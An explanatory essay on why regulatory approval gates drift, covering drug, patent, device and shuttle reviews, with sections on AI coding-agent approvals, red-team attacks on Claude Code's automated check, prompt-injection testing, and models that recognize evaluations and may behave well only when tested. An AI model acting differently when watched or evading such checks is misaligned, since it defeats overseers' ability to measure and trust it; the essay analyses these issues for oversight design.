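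These results are strong evidence against bribery in this setting but weaker evidence for Leaver's own model, since commissioners on longer terms also gain experience, which might make them more willing to open reviews. But she points out that reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. The records also did not consistently show whether the company or the commission had started a review. Companies usually start reviews to raise prices, though, so the lower prices suggest that commissions started the extra ones.

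The size of the effect may not carry over to a licensing office, because a price review is not an approval gate. The mechanism could carry over wherever mistaken refusals draw complaints but mistaken approvals don't. At some gates, mistaken approvals draw the complaints instead.

### Why drug reviewers may be too cautious

Reporters can find patients injured by a new medicine and ask who approved it, but people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page from a website critical of the agency, argues that this makes FDA officials far more afraid of approving a bad drug than of blocking a good one. In the formula, h stays at 100 while b falls from 5 to perhaps 1. With c at zero, the reviewer refuses whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1 percent, although the best threshold for society is still 5 percent.

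Refusing also carried unusually little legal risk for the FDA. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked for the government and in private practice, wrote in 1970 that hardly one judge in a hundred would rule against the agency once it called a product dangerous.

The same page recounts a story from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, though the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller became a prominent critic of the agency, so this may not be a typical case. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) similarly concludes that the agency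 as a whole puts too much weight on harm from drugs it approves, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

#### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

No event did more to shape these incentives than FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide around 1960. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Carpenter called the refusal the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010). President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962, and few reviewers have received so much public credit for a refusal. By October, Congress had passed a stricter drug law.

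Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only on safety grounds. A law passed that year removed the time limit, required proof that a drug worked, and barred its sale until the agency approved it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the law's effect. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

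Something other than the law might have caused the fall, so Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. He estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, and so attributed the whole decline to it. A comparison with Britain supported this. The United States had introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961 but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

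That estimate leaves out any gain in safety, which was a large part of what the public wanted after thalidomide. The fall in new drugs also doesn't measure how strict reviewers were. Companies had to run more expensive trials after 1962 and may have dropped many drugs without applying, so the number of new drugs could have fallen even if the standard for approval stayed the same.

#### Pressure from patients, and Vioxx

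Carpenter's 2004 model adds the option to wait, which the formula leaves out. Approving a drug is hard to undo, and another study may reveal a danger. A regulator that cares about its reputation will therefore wait even when the expected benefits already outweigh the risks, though organized patients make waiting harder.

In the 1980s, new drugs were reaching European patients before American ones, a gap that critics called the drug lag. *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson 2002) describes complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies about reviews that averaged about two and a half years from 1980 to 1992. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that made companies pay fees toward faster reviews. AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and knew the FDA was holding them up, so the harm from delay, which had been nearly invisible, became a public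 embarrassment.

The drug lag has since disappeared, and in recent years the FDA has reviewed drugs faster than any other agency, according to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, an essay by a former FDA employee. MDedge's *FDA Approves Cancer Drugs Faster Than European Agency* reported a comparison by researchers from a patient advocacy group, which found that the median review of a cancer drug took 182 days in the United States and 350 in Europe.

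Changes in the evidence the FDA accepts are a better sign that its effective threshold rose than faster reviews, which may reflect the extra reviewers that the fees paid for. The Asterisk essay reports that the agency became more willing to approve drugs for cancer and rare diseases after small trials or trials with no placebo group. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug center overruled her staff to approve a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite limited evidence that it helped.

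Blame can also make reviewers more cautious again. In September 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had caused heart attacks and strokes, and critics accused the FDA of reacting too slowly. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive later looked at "approvable" letters, which delay a drug until its maker meets further demands. A Tufts University researcher had counted 35 from 2001 through 2004. Starting in January 2006, the FDA sent 36 in less than two years. The magazine could not tell whether the agency had raised its safety standards or was waiting for the criticism to die down. Weaker applications might also explain the increase.

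Vioxx also showed that drug reviewers do not always face consequences for their mistakes. Thalidomide caused striking and unusual birth defects, but when a drug makes heart attacks somewhat more common, the cause is not obvious from any single case, so someone has to look for the pattern. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, observed that the office with authority over drugs already on sale was the one that had approved them. That office had the least reason to reopen those decisions, and the FDA's drug safety office could only advise. Companies had not started 68 percent of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised. Carpenter acknowledged that it is hard to prove concern for reputation caused this neglect, but FDA staff had complained about it as early as 1963.

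#### Too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others

The dispute over the FDA's caution often treats it as a single question with one answer. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked it disease by disease. In the standard trial design, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. A looser limit lets through more useless drugs, with their side effects, but blocks fewer good ones. (This is a different quantity from p, which is the chance that a particular project is harmful after the reviewer has seen the evidence.)

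An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), explains the method. Montazerhodjat and Lo used national health data to score the harm from each disease from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. They then assumed that a new drug had an even chance of working and calculated which trial size and error limit would do the least total harm.

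The 2019 version puts the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the standard one, and the best limit for prostate cancer at 1.2 to 1.5 percent. In the 2015 version, which covers 25 leading causes of death, the standard limit is too strict for 20 and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer.

The exact figures depend on debatable assumptions. If fewer than half of new drugs work, the best limit for every disease becomes stricter. The severity score also averages over everyone who has a disease, so a man dying of prostate cancer counts the same as one whose tumor may never trouble him. But the main result, that one error limit can't suit diseases that differ this much in severity, does not depend on these details. The FDA remains strongly attached to a single limit. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that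 the agency's draft guidance on a more flexible family of statistical methods still puts calibration to the false-positive rate first.

Complaints from patients are a poor substitute for this kind of calculation, because b in the formula depends on how well patients organize, which may not match how much they would gain. People with pancreatic cancer, for example, often die too soon to build a movement like the one AIDS patients built.

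### Which way the threshold moves

How strict a gate is at first depends on the complaints, paperwork and blame for harm that a reviewer faces when the gate begins operating. The threshold drifts only if at least one of these changes. When h is much larger than b and c, the threshold is close to (b + c)/h, so it roughly doubles if complaints and paperwork double or if the blame for harm halves.

Reviewers are most likely to drift toward approval when harm is slow to appear, occurs far away or has many causes, and the same applicants return year after year. Hundreds of projects may together cause a species to decline, and no one can say which consultation was the mistake. An exporter's customer may pass goods on to a weapons program without the licensing office learning of it. Regular applicants learn whom to call and which refusals they can overturn, so b and c can grow even if the law stays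 the same.

Reviewers are more likely to drift toward refusal when harm is sudden and easy to recognize, and when the people who lose from a refusal never find out. A scandal can have the same effect by suddenly raising h. The NRC tightened its licensing after GAO embarrassed it in 2007, even though the fake company had hurt nobody.

The effect of a scandal may not last. When a gate stops most harmful projects, disasters are rare, and reviewers who have never seen one may come to expect little blame for approving, while still hearing complaints about refusals. None of these studies measures how fast the fear of blame fades, but if it does fade, a gate could drift toward approval because it had worked well.

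## Short reviews, and evidence supplied by the applicant

Even a reviewer who isn't worried about complaints or paperwork has to find a reason to refuse. Finding one takes time and attention, and at most gates the applicant supplies the evidence. A reviewer who runs out of time or misses a warning sign can't tell a harmful project from a safe one.

### Fewer hours, more patents

The best evidence about review time comes from the US Patent Office, which grants patents for inventions that are new, useful and not obvious. An examiner has an average of 19 hours per application to read it, search earlier patents and publications, write objections and answer the applicant's replies. The law presumes that applications are valid, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject one must grant it. Examiners who are short of time should therefore grant too many patents, rather than make errors in both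 directions.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) tested this using the office's promotion rules. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by 10 to 15 percent, presumably because senior examiners are expected to work faster. The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and how much examiners in all fields raised their grant rates above the level at the lowest grade.

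| Pay grade | Hours allowed | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

The data covered more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and examiners granted 68 percent of them. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners from grade to grade, so the rise in grant rates can't come from generous examiners winning more promotions. Supervisors assign applications within each technical group roughly at random, so senior examiners should not be getting stronger applications.

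Promotion also brings higher pay and less supervision, but neither seems to explain the rise in grant rates as well as the change in hours does. Examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates tended to fall the longer they stayed in one. Supervision formally decreases only at the last two promotions in the table, while grant rates rose at the earlier ones too. The rejections that declined most were those for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. An examiner who had simply become careless would have less reason to cut back on those in particular.

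More grants would not be a problem if junior examiners had been too strict. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman compared US decisions with those of the European and Japanese patent offices in a later version of the study. Those offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to both offices, patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both than patents granted by GS-7 examiners. This suggests that many of the extra patents were weak, although foreign approval is only a rough measure of validity because foreign examiners make mistakes too.

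In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) looked more closely at drug patents. Some cover a drug's active ingredient, while "secondary" patents cover features such as a slow-release version. After an average promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents also allowed by the European office fell by about 10 percentage points. For active ingredients, the drop was about 2 points and could have been zero. A chemical structure is precise and easy to search for, whereas deciding whether a slow-release pill is obvious takes judgment. The effect was also weaker when US examiners could have consulted the European office's search report, so independent evidence seems to make up for some of the lost time. When the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010, the validity of secondary patents improved.

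These studies show that individual examiners' effective thresholds shift at each promotion. The whole office would drift if its workforce became more senior, or if each application took more work while the hours stayed the same. The second is likely, because the time allotments had barely changed since 1976, apart from the two extra hours, while the number of earlier inventions to search kept growing.

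Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every patent examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would reduce the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, which would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. The office would have to hire more examiners or let applicants wait longer. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the payroll cost. But managers have a reason to favor speed, because the backlog is easy to count, while a bad patent may not come to light until someone challenges it in court.

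### Deadlines and silence

Deadlines can also cut a review short. The 1992 law that made drug companies pay fees came with target dates for FDA decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning.

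The FDA disputed the data. Few drugs are withdrawn, and the confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so moving a few drugs between groups could change the result considerably. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, which could make those approved close to a deadline riskier than those approved early even if the deadline had no effect. The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a list of problems. The study is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the patent research, where applications reach examiners almost at random.

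Some rules, such as those for starting drug trials and for departments consulted on exports, treat silence as consent. To see what difference this makes, suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a year, 50 of them harmful, but has the staff to review only 800. Reviewers choose applications at random and catch 90 percent of the harmful ones they examine.

About 40 of the 800 projects reviewed will be harmful, and reviewers will approve 4 of those by mistake. The other 200 applicants have to wait if no answer counts as a refusal. If it counts as approval instead, all 200 go ahead, including about 10 whose projects are harmful, which raises the number of harmful approvals from 4 to about 14. Companies might also learn to apply when the office is busiest, or to submit applications too long to read in time.

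The two rules also affect whether anyone fixes the shortage. When silence means refusal, the waiting applicants complain, and legislators may pay for more reviewers. When silence means consent, the same applicants are content, and the people at risk probably don't know that nobody read the file.

Silence does less damage if officials can tell quickly which applications are dangerous. An office that could reliably put all 50 harmful applications among the 800 would make only 5 mistakes and spare 200 safe applicants a wait. Silence also does less damage if someone else still has to decide. In export licensing, BIS must rule on an application even if the other departments say nothing, although each office may then assume that another has looked carefully.

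### When bad cases are rare

Reviewers can miss a problem even when they have enough time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among specialists at a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, they missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers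 missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six.

The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, which may have made them more alert. But they also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the experiment (20 percent compared with 27 percent), though that difference could be due to chance. Together these results suggest that the radiologists needed stronger signs of cancer before reporting it when cancer was rare. The equivalent in a licensing office would be a rise in the effective threshold.

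However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly, and can correct themselves if they get the chance. A licensing office that requires a second signature or a waiting period might therefore avoid some of these mistakes.

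Under some conditions, people even become stricter as what they are looking for becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), volunteers began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. The website Big Think describes a version closer to licensing, in which volunteers judged research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers began to object to proposals that had previously seemed acceptable.

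Feedback may explain the difference. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), volunteers who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more targets when the targets became rare. Those who got no feedback raised more false alarms instead. Licensing officers are somewhere in between, since they hear about mistaken refusals much more often than mistaken approvals. None of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback, so we can't predict from them whether licensing officers would miss more problems or raise more false alarms.

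Planted test cases could give reviewers the feedback they lack. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in known ones and gave them feedback afterward. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so testing a licensing office with fake companies might not help it notice a real company with a dangerous product.

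#### Approving a coding agent's commands

Users of AI coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, may face hundreds of approval decisions a day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

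Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone shows little, because most of the commands are probably safe. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

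Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The gate drifted toward routine approval, but it was already very lax at the start. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also stopped reviewing certain commands altogether by writing a standing rule that approved them in advance, which turns a case-by-case gate into something like a general permit.

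The results apply only partly to formal licensing. A licensing officer usually has days or weeks, keeps a written record and does not personally need the project to go ahead. The testers had seconds and worked on code that was not their own, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. Their closest counterpart in licensing is probably an official who approves a long run of routine renewals.

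The same Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading them. Reviewers may therefore decide more carefully when a gate requires a few important decisions than when it requires many small ones.

### Letting the applicant decide when to stop testing

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time depends on what is in the file. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an applicant who pays for tests and decides when to stop and apply. The applicant wants approval whether or not the product is safe, while the reviewer wants to approve only safe products.

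Suppose the company and the reviewer both start out thinking a product has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Approving a safe product brings society 1 unit of benefit and approving a harmful one does 19 units of harm, so approval breaks even when the chance of safety is 95 percent. The company tests in small steps, and the reviewer sees every result. As soon as the estimate reaches 95 percent, the company stops and applies, because another test would cost money and might lower the estimate.

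The company has gathered just enough evidence to get approved. The reviewer correctly believes that exactly 5 percent of the approved products are harmful. On average, each approval is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, so society would do just as well if the reviewer refused every application.

The reviewer can do better by announcing a stricter standard in advance and sticking to it. If testing costs almost nothing, companies will keep testing until a product either passes or proves harmful. If 500 of 1,000 products are harmful, raising the standard from 95 to 99 percent cuts the number of harmful products approved from about 26 to about 5, and all 500 safe products still pass. When tests are expensive, some companies will abandon safe products before reaching 99 percent, so the standard can be too high.

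Sticking to the standard is the hard part. If a company's evidence puts the chance of safety at 97 percent, short of the standard, approving is still better than refusing in that case alone. A reviewer who judges each case separately will approve, and other companies will learn that 97 percent is enough. The next company can then try 96. The effective threshold could drift down to the break-even point even though every decision was reasonable.

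### Repeated attempts

A harmful project is more likely to be approved if the company can reapply after a rejection. Suppose a careful review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a harmful project, and the company may apply five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five reviews reject the project is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so it has a 41 percent chance of being approved. To keep the overall chance at 10 percent, reviewers would have to cut the error rate of each review to about 2 percent.

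Application totals would not reveal the problem. If 100 companies with harmful projects each applied until they won approval or had been rejected five times, they would file about 410 applications and receive about 41 approvals. The approval rate would still be 10 percent, so the gate would look as strict as before.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A reviewer who remembers the first application will probably spot the same flaw in the second, and if every attempt is certain to get the same answer, the chance stays at 10 percent. Attempts become more independent when a new reviewer takes over or when the company can choose among several gates, as device makers can with ethics boards. Running five tests and submitting only the best result has the same effect, and the reviewer doesn't know about the failures.

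The Patent Office lets applicants restart the process repeatedly by filing a new version after each "final" rejection. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* proposes limiting the number of repeat applications for the same invention. Some limit makes sense, but a ban on reapplying would also block companies that had fixed a real defect. A regulator could instead require applicants to list their earlier attempts and explain what has changed.

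### Bargaining over conditions

Many applicants can negotiate instead of reapplying. A patent examiner's first letter usually rejects at least part of the application. The applicant can then narrow the request, and the examiner may grant the narrower version. The narrower patent may be a good result, since the public keeps the right to use whatever the applicant gave up.

A condition justifies approval only if it lowers the risk enough. Suppose a project scores 45 on the earlier scale from 0 to 100, where reviewers must refuse anything above 30. A change that lowers the score to 25 justifies approval, but one that lowers it only to 40 does not. The official record may still describe the project as "approved with conditions" in both cases.

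Conditions are most reliable when the applicant has to meet them before starting and someone else can check that it has. Promises are weaker, such as the one GAO's fake company made to install secure storage, or those drug companies make to run follow-up studies. If a company breaks its promise once its product is on sale, enforcement may mean taking the product away from people who use it, which is harder than refusing approval in the first place.

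Bargaining also gives applicants a reason to ask for more than they need. A company that wants a license for 100 machines might request 200. The reviewer then cuts the number to 100 and records a concession, but the company has what it wanted. Such a deal appeals to the reviewer even when it barely lowers the risk, because a refusal would bring a complaint and more paperwork.

### Tests that AI developers run themselves

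AI developers run many of the safety tests on their own products. Anthropic, for example, designed the study of coding testers and published it when it announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests in Claude Code. The results supported the change, since the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers saw. The comparison may well be right, but a reviewer would want to know how Anthropic chose the commands and whether it ran other studies that it didn't publish.

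Anthropic also had an outside company, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, attack the automated check. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, and after Anthropic had strengthened the check, Apollo tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The check now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Keeping some tests secret prevents a developer from preparing for those exact tests.

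A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested with the automated check on. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 0.4 percent. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the limit is closer to 4 percent. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks developed against the newer models might succeed more often.

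Secret tests are less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked AI models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but a reviewer who sees only test results can't easily rule out that it did.

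Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind, but recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see dangerous behavior only 2 percent of the time. If the regulator had to refuse any model above 5 percent, this one would pass. Running ten times as many tests would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 10 percent.

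## How each approval becomes the standard for the next

Reviewers who can't measure a project's risk directly can still compare it with something they approved earlier, and often they have to. Under US administrative law, an agency that treats two similar applications differently must explain why, and a court can overturn the decision if the explanation is poor. This protects applicants from favoritism, but it also lets an applicant argue for approval by pointing out that its project is nearly the same as a rival's that the agency approved.

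A reviewer who accepts this argument now compares the application with the last one approved rather than with the written test. Precedent also increases the work a refusal takes (c in the earlier formula), because the reviewer has to explain both what is wrong with the application and why the earlier one was different. The reviewer could instead admit that the earlier approval was a mistake, but that invites blame for it.

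### How small steps add up

Suppose a gate's first project scores 10 on the risk scale from 0 to 100. Suppose also that reviewers approve any project at most 10 percent riskier than the one before, and that applicants use the whole allowance every time.

| Approvals after the first | Risk score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 16.1 |
| 7 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 25.9 |
| 15 | 41.8 |

After 15 approvals the risk has quadrupled, although no reviewer accepted more than a small increase. Under a fixed cap of 20, twice the starting level, reviewers would have approved the seventh project and refused the eighth.

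If each approval can allow a fraction g more risk than the last, the risk after n approvals can reach (1 + g)<sup>n</sup> times the original. A smaller allowance only delays the problem. At 5 percent, the risk can more than double by the fifteenth approval, and at 1 percent by the seventieth.

Risk can rise with each approval even if nobody deliberately allows it to. If tests can't distinguish two risks that are within 10 percent of each other, a rule that each project be "no riskier" than the last in effect allows each one to be up to 10 percent riskier. Applicants also choose which precedent to cite, and they will pick the riskiest one they can find. A mistaken approval therefore does more damage at a gate that relies on precedent than at one that applies the written test, where it lets through only one bad project.

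The calculation assumes that applicants benefit from extra risk, such as through lower costs or better performance. Where products tend to get safer over time, comparing each one with its predecessor does little harm.

### The O-rings on the space shuttle

Before each space shuttle launch, managers had to certify the shuttle as ready in a series of flight readiness reviews, which began with the contractors and ended at NASA headquarters. NASA was in effect both applicant and reviewer.

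The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them, and the second ring was there in case the first failed. NASA required a backup for any part whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded about 0.05 inches of one ring's 0.28-inch thickness. A year later, after tests had shown that the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. It then waived the backup requirement and kept flying.

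More erosion appeared on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.09 inches, and laboratory tests indicated that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. They recommended flying again and accepting the possibility of some erosion. From then on, reviewers asked whether the damage was within that margin, even though the original design had allowed no erosion.

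In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol told reviewers that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." That April, gas eroded a ring in a nozzle joint by 0.17 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and reached the second ring. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

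On the night before that launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. They had taken this limit from the coldest earlier flight, so they too were relying on precedent. Mulloy objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. On January 28, 1986, a booster joint failed and all seven people on board died.

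The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organization can come to treat evidence that departs from their expectations as normal. Engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, decided the risk was acceptable, and launched. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before, and managers had mostly followed the rules, since a waiver was itself an official procedure. Vaughan rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken them.

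Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the criteria in these reviews tended to show a "gradually decreasing strictness." He argued that because the rings were never supposed to erode, erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not use the depth of the erosion to calculate a safety margin. The earlier successes were also weak evidence of safety, because by the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss are consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12 percent.

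The damage did not grow as steadily as in the table. Before Challenger, the deepest erosion in the type of joint that failed occurred on the second flight. But reviewers came to accept a wider range of problems, first erosion, then gas leaking past the first ring, and then damage to the second ring. Vaughan also chose a case that ended in disaster, and engineers accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone. Challenger therefore shows how precedent can weaken a gate, but not how often it does.

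### Medical devices that cite earlier devices

NASA's reviewers relied on precedent out of habit, but US law makes it the official test for many medical devices. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may sell a new device, usually without a clinical trial, if the FDA agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

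The predicate may have reached the market by citing an earlier predicate. The oldest devices in these chains were on sale before 1976, when Congress first required review of medical devices, and many of their makers never had to prove them safe. A company can also cite several predicates at once, so a device may combine features in a new way even if every feature has a precedent.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy sold an artificial hip called the ASR XL, in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. Its ancestry included 95 devices and stretched back more than five decades, to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. In 2010 DePuy recalled it, along with a related implant, after about 93,000 patients worldwide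 had received one or the other. In British records, about 13 percent of ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. In 2016 the FDA ended the chain by requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route, compared with a few dozen new devices through full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, while full approval took 1,200.

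Defenders of the route reply that most cleared devices do no harm. Ralph Hall, a law professor, found that more than 99 percent of the devices cleared from 2005 to 2009 had not been subject to the most serious type of recall. Critics often cite Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), which found that 80 of the 113 devices in such recalls over the same years had come through the 510(k) route. The two findings are compatible because about 15,000 devices were cleared in those five years, and 80 is roughly 0.5 percent of that.

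Hall's figure is good evidence that the route works for ordinary products. A new thermometer that closely resembles an old one doesn't need a trial, and requiring one would keep useful improvements off the market. But an average over thousands of mostly low-risk devices is weak evidence about the few implants where a long chain could be dangerous. Recalls also miss harm that nobody has traced to a device. An Institute of Medicine panel concluded in 2011 that the route could not reliably screen for safety because it was designed to test equivalence. The panel recommended replacing the route, though it did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

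Critics have also complained, with reason, that companies cite very old predicates, which may never have been properly tested. But a moving benchmark allows more drift than an old one. If reviewers had compared every project in the table with the first, they would have refused the second increase.

### AI models compared with their own predecessors

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they require. These frameworks contain their own forms of the predicate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions adapted from a model that did not reach the "High" capability threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. It is unclear whether a version exempted under this rule can be the basis for exempting its own successors, as one medical device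 can be the predicate for the next.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) handles this better by comparing a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, even if several others came in between. Ten successive improvements of 3 percent therefore count as one improvement of 34 percent, which reviewers are more likely to notice.

Another of its provisions is closer to the shuttle reviews. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level of capability. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. The critical level stays the same, and the update is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But a technical reason for moving a threshold doesn't rule out drift, since Thiokol's engineers also had calculations to support their new erosion limit.

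### Lowering safeguards after a rival's release

A developer can also compare its model with a competitor's. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to what is already available, and it is often easier to estimate than total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider measuring marginal risk generally sensible but object to using competitors as the baseline. They found that at least six of the 13 organizations with safety frameworks used this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. For example, Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

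OpenAI has the most explicit clause. It may lower its requirements in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer." Critics singled out the clause when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was replacing the framework, but OpenAI was still applying it in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

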